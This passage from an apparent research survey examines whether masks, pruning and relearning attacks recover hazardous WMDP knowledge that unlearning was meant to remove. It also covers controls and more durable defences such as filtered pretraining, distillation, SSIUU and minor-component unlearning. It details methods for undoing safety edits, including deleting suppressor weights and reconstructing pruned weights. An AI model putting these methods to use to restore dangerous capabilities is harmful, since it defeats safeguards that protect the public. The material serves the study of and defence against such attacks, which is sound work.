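To check that the deletions caused the change, the researchers restored one component at a time in a masked Llama-3-8B. Restoring a single part of an early feed-forward layer moved the model considerably closer to its original personality, while restoring the attention component they tested had little effect.

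The masked models lost at most 1.6 percentage points on MMLU and 2.2 on a test of everyday reasoning. The MMLU drop may understate the damage, because even the unmasked model scored only 37.8% in this evaluation. Kolbeinsson and colleagues measured 52% on a copy of Llama-3-8B that an unlearning edit had weakened.

A rule that only averages activations over a few examples can teach a model few new answers, so the personas must come mostly from what the model learned in pretraining. However, the models could also adopt personas to some degree when prompted, and no edit had tried to remove that ability.

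The same rule could leave the suppressor intact in an unlearned model, as Wanda may have done in the tests by Che and colleagues. An adversary might do better to reverse the rule and delete the weights that respond most distinctively to hazardous text, while protecting those needed for general ability.

### Trained masks and unlearned knowledge

A limited literature search found no experiment that trains a mask on an unlearned language model, so it is an open question how much better a trained mask would perform than one built from a single ranking.

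The earlier four-weight model suggests one way it could help. Weight A adds 3.0 to the score for the hazardous answer, B adds 0.5, C subtracts 5.0 and D subtracts 1.5. D also adds 2.5 on an ordinary question. Suppose the adversary trains the mask on both questions, with a logistic output as before. The model's error, one minus the probability of the correct answer, is 0.95 on the hazardous question and 0.01 on the ordinary one.

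To update each weight's score, the method multiplies the weight's contribution to each question by the error on that question, adds the results for both questions, and multiplies the sum by the learning rate. Before that last step, A's score rises by 2.86 and B's by 0.49, while D's falls by 1.41 and C's by 4.77. If all the scores start equal and the mask keeps three weights, it deletes only C, and the model gives the hazardous answer. The unsigned ranking, which had a looser cut-off, also deleted A.

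Training can also correct a bad deletion, which a single ranking cannot do. If the mask deleted D as well as C, the error on the ordinary question would grow to 0.09 and the error on the hazardous one would shrink to 0.03. D's score would then start to rise, and with enough steps D could return if the cut-off allowed it.

An attack that does not use a mask gives some idea of what to expect. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) computed a direction associated with unlearning and subtracted it from the activations of an unlearned model, which recovered more than half of the performance lost on the English forget set. The paper derived the direction from authors in the retain set to avoid feeding the forgotten facts back in. Much of the knowledge was evidently still in the model, though a mask would have to produce a similar shift in activations by deleting weights.

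*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a case that would be harder for a mask. Gradient ascent had lowered the score of Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, from 78.9 to 0. Further training brought the knowledge back, but rounding the weights to 4 bits, special prompts, jailbreaks and examples placed in the prompt did not. The researchers conclude that small disturbances are not enough to recover from this state and that explicit changes to the weights are required. A trained mask falls between the two, because it can delete any number of weights but leaves the rest unchanged.

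Testing a trained mask on an unlearned model can take less compute than full fine-tuning. RMU changes only three layers, and *Mask Fine-Tuning* has trained masks over four layers in models with up to 14 billion weights. A mask search limited to the edited layers would therefore need relatively few scores.

A success would be harder to interpret, because the results on BERT show that a mask can learn a lot from a few thousand examples. A high score from a mask that the adversary trained on hazardous questions and answers would be weaker evidence that the knowledge had survived than the same score from a single ranking.

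## How to tell recovered knowledge from knowledge the mask supplies

Since even a small mask can encode WMDP's whole answer key, a high score on the questions used to train the mask is almost no evidence of what the unlearned model still knew. Attacks that carry far less information raise the same doubt. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined the optimised prefix that Łucki and colleagues put in front of biology questions. The prefix had 100 tokens (words or fragments of words), each drawn from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could carry 100 · log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. At two bits per answer, encoding the right option for 55% of about 1,300 questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the prefix could have supplied all the answers it appeared to recover.

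A prefix with room for the answers may still not contain them. Łucki and colleagues optimised theirs on fewer than ten samples, and it is hard to see how that could have given it the answers to more than a thousand other questions. Feng and colleagues tried to show that a prefix can pick up answers this way. They trained a small Llama model on the biology test until it overfitted, then optimised a prefix using that model and seven of the questions. When they gave the prefix to the ordinary version of the model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have carried over answers from the overfitted model, or it may just have made a small model better at multiple-choice questions. Optimising a second prefix on a model that had never seen the test would help to distinguish between these explanations.

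### Masks on random networks

The same problem came up earlier in research on what language models encode about grammar. Researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to label parts of speech. If it succeeded, they could not tell whether the model already encoded the parts of speech or the probe had learned them. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) replaced the probe with a mask on the model itself and ran the same search on networks that encoded no grammar.

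The experiments used three versions of BERT. The first was the pretrained model. The second kept the pretrained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words), but its encoder (the blocks that combine information from different words) was reset to random values. The third had both reset. The tasks were labelling parts of speech, parsing (working out which word in a sentence depends on which) and finding names of people, places and organisations.

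| Task and method | Pretrained | Encoder reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech, probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Parts of speech, fine-tuning | 95.7 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| Parsing, mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Parsing, probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Parsing, fine-tuning | 89.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Names, mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names, probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |
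| Names, fine-tuning | 93.7 | 81.8 | 70.1 |

In the control, a mask on a random encoder scored 87.5 on part-of-speech tagging, because the embeddings alone are often enough to identify a word's part of speech. That score therefore does not prove that an encoder understands grammar. Parsing depends more on context, and on that task the pretrained encoder scored 33 points higher than the random one.

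The table also supports the idea that a mask is a better diagnostic than fine-tuning. On parsing, masks scored 47 points higher on the pretrained model than on the fully random one. Fine-tuning scored only 15 points higher, because it could teach the random network most of the task. The mask's advantage over the probe is less general than Cao and colleagues suggest. Masks scored higher than the probe on the pretrained model, but on random networks they scored much lower than the probe only when the task was finding names and everything had been reset.

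Cao and colleagues also varied how much information the mask could hold. They treated the encoder as 72 square matrices, each 768 by 768. Their usual mask has one entry per neuron, or about 55,000 entries, while a mask that can only keep or delete whole matrices has 72. Even the 72-bit mask did well on parts of speech and parsing, whereas the probe's accuracy fell steeply at around 20,000 bits. Seventy-two bits are too few to encode English grammar, so the pretrained model must have supplied nearly all of it. However, the count excludes the output layer trained with every mask, which has hundreds of weights for each possible label and which a mask-only adversary could not add.

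*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) used the control on a subtler claim. The researchers trained networks to find the odd one out among four pictures or four sentences. In one task, three of the pictures showed a shape inside another shape and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. They then froze the network and trained a mask to isolate the part that judges "inside" and ignores "touching". Since the mask was trained on examples of "inside", it could have learned the distinction from them.

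To guard against this, Lepori and colleagues first measured how much better the masked network did on puzzles that depended on "inside" than on puzzles that depended on "touching". They then inverted the mask, which should produce the opposite pattern, and repeated everything on randomly initialised models. Three of their main results, including one for a mask meant to isolate judging how many shapes a picture contains, did not differ significantly from the random models' results. All the others did, so in those cases the masks had isolated something the models learned in training.

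Random networks are a weak control for an unlearned language model. A low score on a random network shows only that the search cannot build the capability from random weights. It might still build the capability from a model that reads English and knows ordinary biology. Cao and colleagues also mostly used masks on whole neurons, which the theorems suggest are much worse at building capabilities than masks on individual weights.

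### Facts the attacker has not seen

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, addressed this problem by splitting the removed facts into two sets, T and V. The attacker may use only T, and the test covers only V. The facts have to be independent, so that learning when Pac-Man came out (1980), for example, should not help anyone guess when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. If an attack that uses only T raises accuracy on V, the answers to V must have come from the weights.

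Behind the test is a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to some question, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The edit has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, a model trained on that history would have had slightly different weights. After complete removal, nobody could tell from the weights which of the two histories the model had learned.

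Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers, mainly on Llama-3-8B. They limited each edit so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on retained material. Three of their sets of facts came from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into unrelated subjects, and 785 WMDP questions left from 3,260 after they dropped near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. The attacker fine-tuned on 628 facts and the test used 157 others.

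On all three sets, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. Unlike the recovered share, this ratio gives credit for guessing. If the original scored 60%, for example, an unlearned model with a ratio of 88% would score about 53%, and would have recovered 79% of the original's advantage over the 25% expected from guessing. Stronger edits did little to prevent this. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, fine-tuning still brought back the dates.

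Their fourth set, which gave a different result, consisted of randomly generated names and birth years that they taught to the model by fine-tuning and then made it forget. In the first version of the paper, the attack recovered these birthdays too. A reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and they found that some names appeared more than once with different years. After they removed the duplicates, the ratio dropped below 35% for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers, but stayed high for RMU. If the original model scored 90%, a ratio of 35% would be a score of about 31%. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same attack, so two of the three methods seem to have removed the information.

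Another of Deeb and Roger's experiments suggests that the attack does work on random facts when they are still in the weights, even though such facts have nothing in common for fine-tuning to exploit. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it forget some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so the first half still held the facts. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack quickly returned it to 83%.

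Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning are shallow and easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks that use such facts make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from pretraining. TOFU is one such benchmark, because models learn about its fictional authors through fine-tuning. If a mask failed to recover those facts, that would be poor evidence that it would also fail to recover knowledge of hazardous biology. Their evidence comes from a single dataset, and the concern does not apply to every unlearning method, because the RMU model that Yang and colleagues retrained on TOFU regained nearly all it had lost.

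The same split works for masks. The adversary ranks the weights or trains the mask on T, and the test uses only V. Dang and colleagues came close to this when they computed masks from cybersecurity text and recovered biology knowledge. But the control can miss knowledge that is still in the network. If an edit hides each fact behind its own suppressor, a mask fitted to T will delete the suppressors for T and leave those for V in place. Deeb and Roger point out that the control also cannot be used for skills, because someone who learns to program from one set of exercises can solve others.

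### Models that never had the capability

Facts about different people can share patterns that nobody intended. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the fictional authors in TOFU and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. The model could not have remembered these authors, so the questions must contain patterns that help with the answers. In a test on held-out facts, this gain would have looked like recovery.

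Running the attack on a model that never saw the removed data catches cases where knowledge supplied by the mask is mistaken for recovered knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) states that further training on harmless data should not bring back the forgotten material in a model retrained without it, although it often does in unlearned models. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also uses a retrained model as its reference.

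Jain and colleagues made this comparison with models of 91 million weights that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models in three ways to stop writing plot twists. In the first, they left all stories with twists out of the fine-tuning data. In the other two, they also put the word "Twist" in the instructions for stories without twists, either adding it or replacing "Foreshadowing" with it. They then trained every model on stories with twists and used a classifier with 92% accuracy to count how many of the model's stories had one. The baseline had seen no twists in pretraining.

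| Model | Before | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists left out | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| "Twist" added | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| "Twist" substituted | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Twists left out, lower learning rate | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| "Twist" added, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| "Twist" substituted, lower learning rate | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
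| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

After 30 steps, between 44% and 88% of the edited models' stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the baseline's. The baseline had caught up by 3,000 steps even though it never had the capability to begin with, so a high rate at that point isn't enough to show that a model has recovered it.

The early gap is hard to interpret because four of the six edited models were still writing many twists when retraining began. The other two started at 12%, level with the baseline, and reached 56% and 44%. Nearly all the percentages are close to multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories, which would put these two models four and two stories ahead of the baseline. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence, because it fell faster in the edited models and ended below the baseline's lowest loss.

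In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) separate recovered from newly learned behaviour more cleanly, using a behaviour they planted themselves. They trained a backdoor into an image classifier, then edited its last layer until the trigger rarely worked. One training step on 120 clean and eight poisoned images brought the backdoor back. In a classifier that had never had the backdoor, the trigger had almost no effect after the same step.

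They also warn that a model never trained on the removed data may score above zero. A probe can often pick out a class of images the network has never seen, because the class resembles others in its training data. They therefore train several models without the removed data, from different random starts, and use the range of their scores as the target. A score well above this range suggests that the edit hid the data, and a score well below it suggests that the edit damaged more than retraining would have.

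### Scores without usable answers

A model can answer some multiple-choice questions from the options alone, without reading the question. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used three language models to find such questions in the WMDP biology set, and removing them left 868 of the 1,273. A mask that restores only the ability to compare options could raise the score on the 405 removed questions without recovering any knowledge of biology.

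How an answer is scored also matters. With the optimised prefix, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% on the biology questions when they took the most probable letter from A to D as the model's answer, but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out. After fine-tuning attacks, particularly on NPO models, the score recovered when they compared the probabilities of the letters but not when they compared those of the answer texts. The format also affected which edit looked better. In a search for short prompts that produce the right answer, both NPO and RMU seemed to have removed some knowledge when the model chose a letter. When the model wrote the answer out, the search succeeded more often on the NPO model than on the original.

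A small 2026 experiment examined the model's written reasoning for such recovered answers. A direction associated with the forgotten material was removed from the activations of unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from 28.0% to 53.9% for RMU and from 34.3% to 57.9% for a variant of RMU. In a sample of questions on which the model's choice had changed, its reasoning supported the correct answer only 40% of the time for RMU and 47% for the variant. In most of the others, the explanation was incoherent or contradicted the chosen option.

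This does not mean that more than half of the recovery was false, because 30% to 37% of the explanations were also contradictory or incoherent on questions that the same models got right both before and after the attack. The figure for the original model was about 7%. The edits had evidently damaged the models' ability to explain their answers, and the attack did not repair it. NPO's score rose from 26.6% to 56.4%, but this is harder to accept as recovery because the model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt.

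In the experiment, a model edited with gradient difference rose from 26.4% to 54.1% on hazardous biology after training on school mathematics. This gain was probably general repair, as in the *TRIAGE* test of a damaged Zephyr model, because the model's MMLU score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%. The RMU model's biology score rose by 41 points after the same training, but its MMLU score fell slightly.

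Łucki et al. and Dang et al. measured their pruned models' accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions, which doesn't show how much knowledge a user could get those models to write out.

### A test for mask-only recovery

One experiment can combine these controls, using an original model, an unlearned copy and a never-trained baseline of the same design. The baseline should also go through the unlearning edit, so that a mask that only repairs damage from the edit helps both models alike. Pretraining a baseline is expensive, but *Deep Ignorance* has already pretrained language models on data filtered to leave out hazardous biology, and an unfiltered model from the same recipe could serve as the original. This would avoid the problem with TOFU, because the knowledge would come from pretraining.

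The questions could be the 868 that resist shortcuts, minus near-duplicates. The experimenter divides them into five parts and uses three to search for the mask, the fourth to choose the cut-off and other settings, and the fifth to test the result, rotating until every part has served as the test. The settings should be chosen and tested on separate questions. Deeb and Roger instead picked the best learning rate and stopping point by the score on V itself, and Dang and colleagues chose among 25 masks in a similar way.

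The same search then runs on all three models, with the same data, number of steps and limit on deletions. Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers state an "injection budget" for every attack, a cap on how much information it may add to the model. For a mask, the natural budget is the number of bits needed to specify which weights it deletes. Repeating the test at several budgets would give a curve like the rows of the story table, where the early columns were the informative ones. A search on a randomly initialised model shows what the data and the mask can achieve when the model has no prior knowledge.

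Let O, U and N be the test scores of the original, unlearned and never-trained models, each after its own mask. The share of the capability that the mask uncovered is then roughly

(U − N) / (O − N).

Suppose the unlearned model scores 30% before the mask and 54% after it, and the original scores 64% with or without a mask. The ordinary recovered share is 24/34, or 71%. If the masked baseline scores 32%, the new share is 22/32, or 69%, and nearly all of the apparent recovery came from knowledge still in the model. If the masked baseline scores 52%, the new share is 2/12, or 17%, and the mask supplied most of the apparent recovery. With 868 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a two-point lead over the baseline could be chance.

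| Score on unseen facts, unlearned model | Score on unseen facts, never-trained baseline | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stays where it was | Uncovering |
| Rises | Rises about as much | Building, from general knowledge or patterns in the questions |
| Rises | Rises, but less | Some of each |
| Does not rise, though the score on the search questions does | The same | Building: the mask has stored the answers it was fitted to |

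To count as practically useful recovery, a gain should also appear when the model writes out its answers, and the model's general ability should not rise with it. For a skill such as programming, testing on unseen exercises cannot show whether the mask recovered the skill or supplied it, so this has to be judged from the comparison with the baseline alone.

It is also useful to test random masks that delete the same number of weights in each layer as the learned mask. If they also restore the unseen facts, the choice of weights did not matter. This would still be the clearest evidence that masking uncovers knowledge already in the network, because a random mask contains no information about biology.

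A mask that recovers nothing on any model is harder to interpret. The search may be too weak, which the experimenter can check by running it on a model known to still hold the facts, such as the one Deeb and Roger made by training the two halves separately. Even a search that passes this check can miss knowledge that no mask can reach. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, for any model, it is possible to construct another with identical outputs that also contains all the original's features, connected to the output by weights of zero. Fine-tuning could make those weights nonzero and bring the features back into use, but a mask leaves them at zero.

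## Edits built to last, and what a mask could do against them

Gradient difference, NPO and RMU change a finished model only slightly, and fine-tuning has largely undone all three. Developers designed newer methods to make removal last, and some of the resulting models withstand thousands of steps of further training. Those results are relevant to a mask-only adversary only insofar as they reflect what is still in the weights, which varies a good deal between methods.

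### Leaving the data out of pretraining

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of the weights is never to train on it. *Deep Ignorance* describes models trained on filtered data, which could serve as a never-trained baseline. The researchers used a language model to compile a blocklist of terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed a simple word search against the list, and the strict filter discarded the rest. A milder filter, used in the last stage of training, ran the flagged documents through a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

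The researchers then pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filtered-out text, and saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the models trained without it. Those models substantially resisted fine-tuning on biothreat text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, whereas attackers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

A model trained on filtered data has no suppressor for a mask to remove, because nobody edited it. The facts never entered its weights either, except where the filter missed something. An adversary would have to build the capability using facts from another source. Masks have at best roughly matched fine-tuning when both started from the same weights and learned from the same data, so if a filtered model learns slowly from a text through fine-tuning, it would probably learn no faster through a mask.

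Filtering also has limits. The filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt, and an attack that combined such prompts with fine-tuning broke every defence the researchers tried. Training stopped when the models could reach only about 50% on the WMDP biology questions, and a more capable model might infer more of the missing facts from the science that the filter let through. Above all, a developer has to choose what to filter before pretraining begins, so anyone who discovers an unwanted capability later has to edit the model or start again.

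### Copying the behaviour into other weights

An edited model can behave just like one trained on filtered data and still hold the knowledge that the edit was meant to remove. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this with models of 100 million weights. They pretrained one model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until the two almost agreed. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the one that had been bilingual learned it much faster. A randomly initialised network trained to imitate the same English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The researchers found the same pattern when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division.

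This kind of imitation is called distillation, and the result suggests removing a capability by unlearning it with any ordinary method and then distilling the edited model into a fresh network. Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible words on the forget set. The distilled copies relearned much more slowly than the edited models they imitated, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

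How well a copy resisted relearning depended on the quality of the first edit. In arithmetic, the model edited with RMU had 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the model edited with MaxEnt. The copy of the RMU model resisted relearning less well than the copy of the MaxEnt model.

A fresh network trained on the edited model's outputs learns only what those outputs convey. It has no old computation hidden behind a suppressor, so a mask-only adversary is in nearly the same position as with a model trained on filtered data. The drawback is having to train a whole network again.

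To reduce that cost, the researchers developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the edited model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) · θ + α · β · N,

where θ is the list of edited weights, N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network, and α and β set the amount of damage. Distillation continues until the copy regains 95% of the edited model's performance on the retained task, or has gone through the pretraining data once. More damage gave more resistance and took more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

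The damage mostly shrinks the weights. In their main comparison, the researchers set α to 0.6 and β to 0.1, so each weight became 0.4 times its old value plus 0.06 times the noise. If the weights and the noise vary about equally, the damaged weights correlate at about 0.99 with the old ones. Shrinking alone scales down a capability and its suppressor together. In the toy model with one fact, where the path contributes 4.0 and the suppressor −6.0, multiplying both by 0.75 gives 3.0 and −4.5. Deleting the suppressor would then raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.18 to 0.95. The lasting protection must therefore come from the distillation, which trains the network to rebuild the abilities that the edited model displays and does not reward it for rebuilding the others.

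That makes the test on hazardous knowledge, WMDP, the least reassuring one. The researchers used Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, with α at 0.25 and β at 0, which simply multiplies the weights by 0.75. They then distilled on text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data. UNDO still made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to relearning, but it lowered MMLU scores by 4.9 points on average, and other methods offered similar trade-offs. After so little retraining, remnants of the old computation that a mask could use are more likely to remain than in a network distilled from scratch.

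The researchers measured resistance in the language and arithmetic experiments by fine-tuning on the forget set. On WMDP they ran seven attacks, which varied the data, question format and learning rate and also included perturbations of the model.

The paper's lead author has since become more doubtful about editing finished models at all. The author now thinks that robust removal requires heavy damage, though heavy damage does not guarantee it, and that the amount needed probably depends on the model's size, its training and the capability. Robust unlearning with little compute may be impossible, because abilities share weights and removing one means reorganising the rest. This view is a conjecture based on experiments.

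### Preventing suppressors from forming

Yang and colleagues, who found neurons that suppress forgotten answers in unlearned models, also designed a method to stop training from creating them. Their method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference:

L + λ · Σ (Aᵢ(t) − Aᵢ(t−1))², where Aᵢ = wᵢ · ∂P/∂wᵢ.

Here L is the gradient-difference loss, P is the probability of the answer to be forgotten, and t is the training step. The sum covers the weights with negative attribution A, which lower the answer's probability. A is the same product that pruning attacks use to choose which weights to delete, except that it uses the probability in place of the loss. SSIUU therefore makes training less likely to produce the weights that a mask would remove.

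The penalty measures change from the previous step rather than from the original model, so suppressors can still grow if they grow slowly. If a weight's attribution falls from 0 to −5 in one step, the penalty is 25. If it falls by the same amount in 100 equal steps, the penalties add up to only 0.25.

Yang and colleagues retrained each unlearned model on 10% or 30% of the forget set and tested it on the rest. The table gives accuracy on facts about celebrities for two models of three billion weights, and overlap with the correct answers on TOFU. KLUE, an earlier method, edits only a tenth of the feed-forward neurons, and DPO again trains the model to refuse.

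| Method | Llama, celebrities (30%) | Qwen, celebrities (10%) | Qwen, celebrities (30%) | Llama, TOFU (10%) | Llama, TOFU (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 73% | 53% | 67% | 49% | 54% |
| Gradient difference | 55% | 28% | 43% | 45% | 52% |
| DPO | 47% | 48% | 59% | 87% | 89% |
| NPO | 19% | 23% | 48% | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| RMU | 76% | 42% | 47% | 88% | 91% |
| KLUE | 63% | 33% | 48% | 44% | 49% |
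| SSIUU | 14% | 5% | 29% | 32% | 38% |

SSIUU has the lowest score in every column, but the celebrity scores come from about twenty questions with three options each, so its lead over NPO on Llama amounts to roughly one question. The TOFU results are more reliable. SSIUU ends 13 or 14 points below gradient difference there, which is the fairest comparison because gradient difference is the same method without the penalty. SSIUU's scores of 32% and 38% may reflect hardly any recovered knowledge, since Llama-2-7B had scored 36% on a similar measure before learning anything about the invented authors.

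The penalty did not reduce retained knowledge relative to gradient difference. On Llama, the SSIUU model kept 84.7% accuracy on other celebrity facts, compared with 81.0% for gradient difference and 89.2% for the original model. But the penalty's strength, λ, needs careful tuning. With a λ ten times smaller, the model was highly vulnerable to retraining, and with one ten times larger, it lost more of the knowledge it should have kept.

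The most relevant evidence for a mask comes from decoding the model's intermediate layers. After gradient difference, these layers favoured the correct answer over a random wrong one at a rate far below chance. After SSIUU, the rate was close to 50%, as expected if the layers neither support nor oppose the answer. A mask would then have few suppressors to remove.

Because the training penalised a particular score, it might have favoured kinds of suppression that attribution misses. The score would then be a poor guide to how much suppression is left. Yang and colleagues attacked their models only by retraining. An additional test, deleting the weights whose attributions are still the most negative, would take little compute.

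### Changing directions that relearning hardly touches

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated why fine-tuning reverses unlearning so quickly. They found the principal components of a layer's activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary, ordered from most to least variation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning changed the activations mainly along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Relearning reversed much less of the change along the minor directions.

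Their theory approximates the network as linear in its weights. The share of the edit that relearning reverses along direction k after T steps is then about

1 − e^(−c · σₖ² · T),

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time an attack has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 4.5% along the second.

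Minor component unlearning (MCU) uses this difference. Before computing the unlearning loss, it subtracts from each activation the part along the average activation and the strongest components, so training must act mostly on the minor directions. The researchers added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which trains the feed-forward layers to give outputs perpendicular to their original ones on the forget set. They also combined MCU with CIR, an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of the weight updates. They compared MCU with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a model so that small changes to its weights do not undo the edit.

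The attack followed Deeb and Roger's design. The attacker fine-tuned the model on 80% of the forgotten questions, and the test used the other 20%. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack.

| Edit | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 57.6% | 64.0% |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6% | 26.7 → 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9% | 28.0 → 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8% | 29.9 → 58.8% |
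| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2% | 22.1 → 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 → 28.5% | 25.9 → 31.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6% | 22.8 → 26.4% |

The last row is a strong result for an edit made after pretraining, because random guessing would score 25% and the model's MMLU score fell by less than a point. But most of the improvement comes from CIR. MCU alone barely helped RMU, and adding SAM to CIR worked better on cybersecurity than adding MCU. The held-out fifths contain only about 41 and 29 questions, so differences of a few points are uncertain. Xiao and colleagues also ran an attack that trained the edited model's activations to match the original model's. It raised the last edit's score to only 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology.

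The theory explains why gradual training restores the minor directions slowly. It doesn't apply to deletion, which removes a weight's whole contribution at once, even along directions where the activations vary little. What a mask could do depends mainly on whether training weakened the old path or added a suppressor. MLP Breaking's loss depends only on a layer's total output, so it can be equally low in both cases.

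Some of the protection might also work against masks chosen by gradient scores, because a suppressor confined to minor directions may get low scores on hazardous text. An adversary who searches for masks another way would not have this difficulty. The researchers focused on relearning attacks and left tests such as rounding to future work.

### Removing knowledge by zeroing weights

A developer can also use a mask to make the edit. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, removed abilities by deleting neurons. They divided each neuron's average activity on the forget set by its average activity on the retain set, then deleted the neurons with the highest ratios. They did this in steps of 2% and recomputed the ratios each time, partly because other parts of a network often take over when one part is removed.

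Broad skills were hard to remove without damaging others. In a model with 6.7 billion weights, cutting accuracy on computer code by about 80% also cut accuracy on general text by 20%. When accuracy on general text fell by only 5%, accuracy on code fell by about 35%. Narrower behaviour was easier to remove. Deleting 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in Llama-2-7B reduced the share of toxic comments it generated from 1.5% to zero, while its MMLU score fell from 33.6% to 33.0%.

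This kind of edit blocks the simplest attack because it adds no suppressor for the adversary to remove, and a mask cannot restore a weight that has been set to zero. But other weights may still hold the same knowledge, and the original network may have contained weights that opposed the correct answer, which the adversary can delete. Suppose three neurons in the original network contribute 2.5, 1.5 and −0.8 to the correct answer, giving it a probability of 0.96. The developer deletes the first, which lowers the probability to 0.67. An adversary who then deletes the third raises it to 0.82.

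Pochinkov and Schoots expected pruning to eradicate behaviour more thoroughly than other methods do but, because of the cost, did not test retraining. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested it on smaller models that find names of people, places and organisations in text. They deleted the half of the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. In DistilBERT, the F1 score, which combines missed names and false alarms, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two passes through the training data raised it to 0.915. The concept reappeared in earlier layers, often in neurons that had responded to related words.

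Retraining changes the surviving weights, so this attack can do far more than a mask. The recovery is also weak evidence that the concept survived the pruning, because the network may simply have learned the task again. The retraining used the same labelled data as the original fine-tuning, which took only three passes.

In *Roots Beneath the Cut*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) recovered pruned concepts in Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, without data or training. The pruning method, ConceptPrune, had zeroed the weights tied to a concept such as "church" or "parachute". The zeros show where those weights were, and the surviving weights help to predict their values, because the rows of a weight matrix tend to be combinations of a few shared patterns. For example, if a row is twice the row 0.2, −0.3 and only its first weight, 0.4, survives, the missing weight is −0.6.

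Real matrices follow such patterns only loosely, so the estimates are rough. They had the correct sign for more than 70% of the deleted weights, and signs mattered most. When the researchers restored the true sizes with random signs, the model drew the erased concept even worse than before the attack. Their attack therefore keeps only the largest 60% of the estimates, whose signs are the most reliable, and gives each one the size of the largest surviving weight in the same neuron.

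The measure was how often an image classifier recognised the concept in the generated pictures. Averaged over twelve kinds of object, the rate was 93% originally, 8% after pruning and 54% after the attack, which took seven minutes. The attack therefore reversed 54% of the drop caused by pruning. Here too the attacker writes new values into the model, which a mask-only adversary may not do. But the result counts against the idea that zeroing weights destroys information, since about half the lost capability was predictable from the weights that remained.

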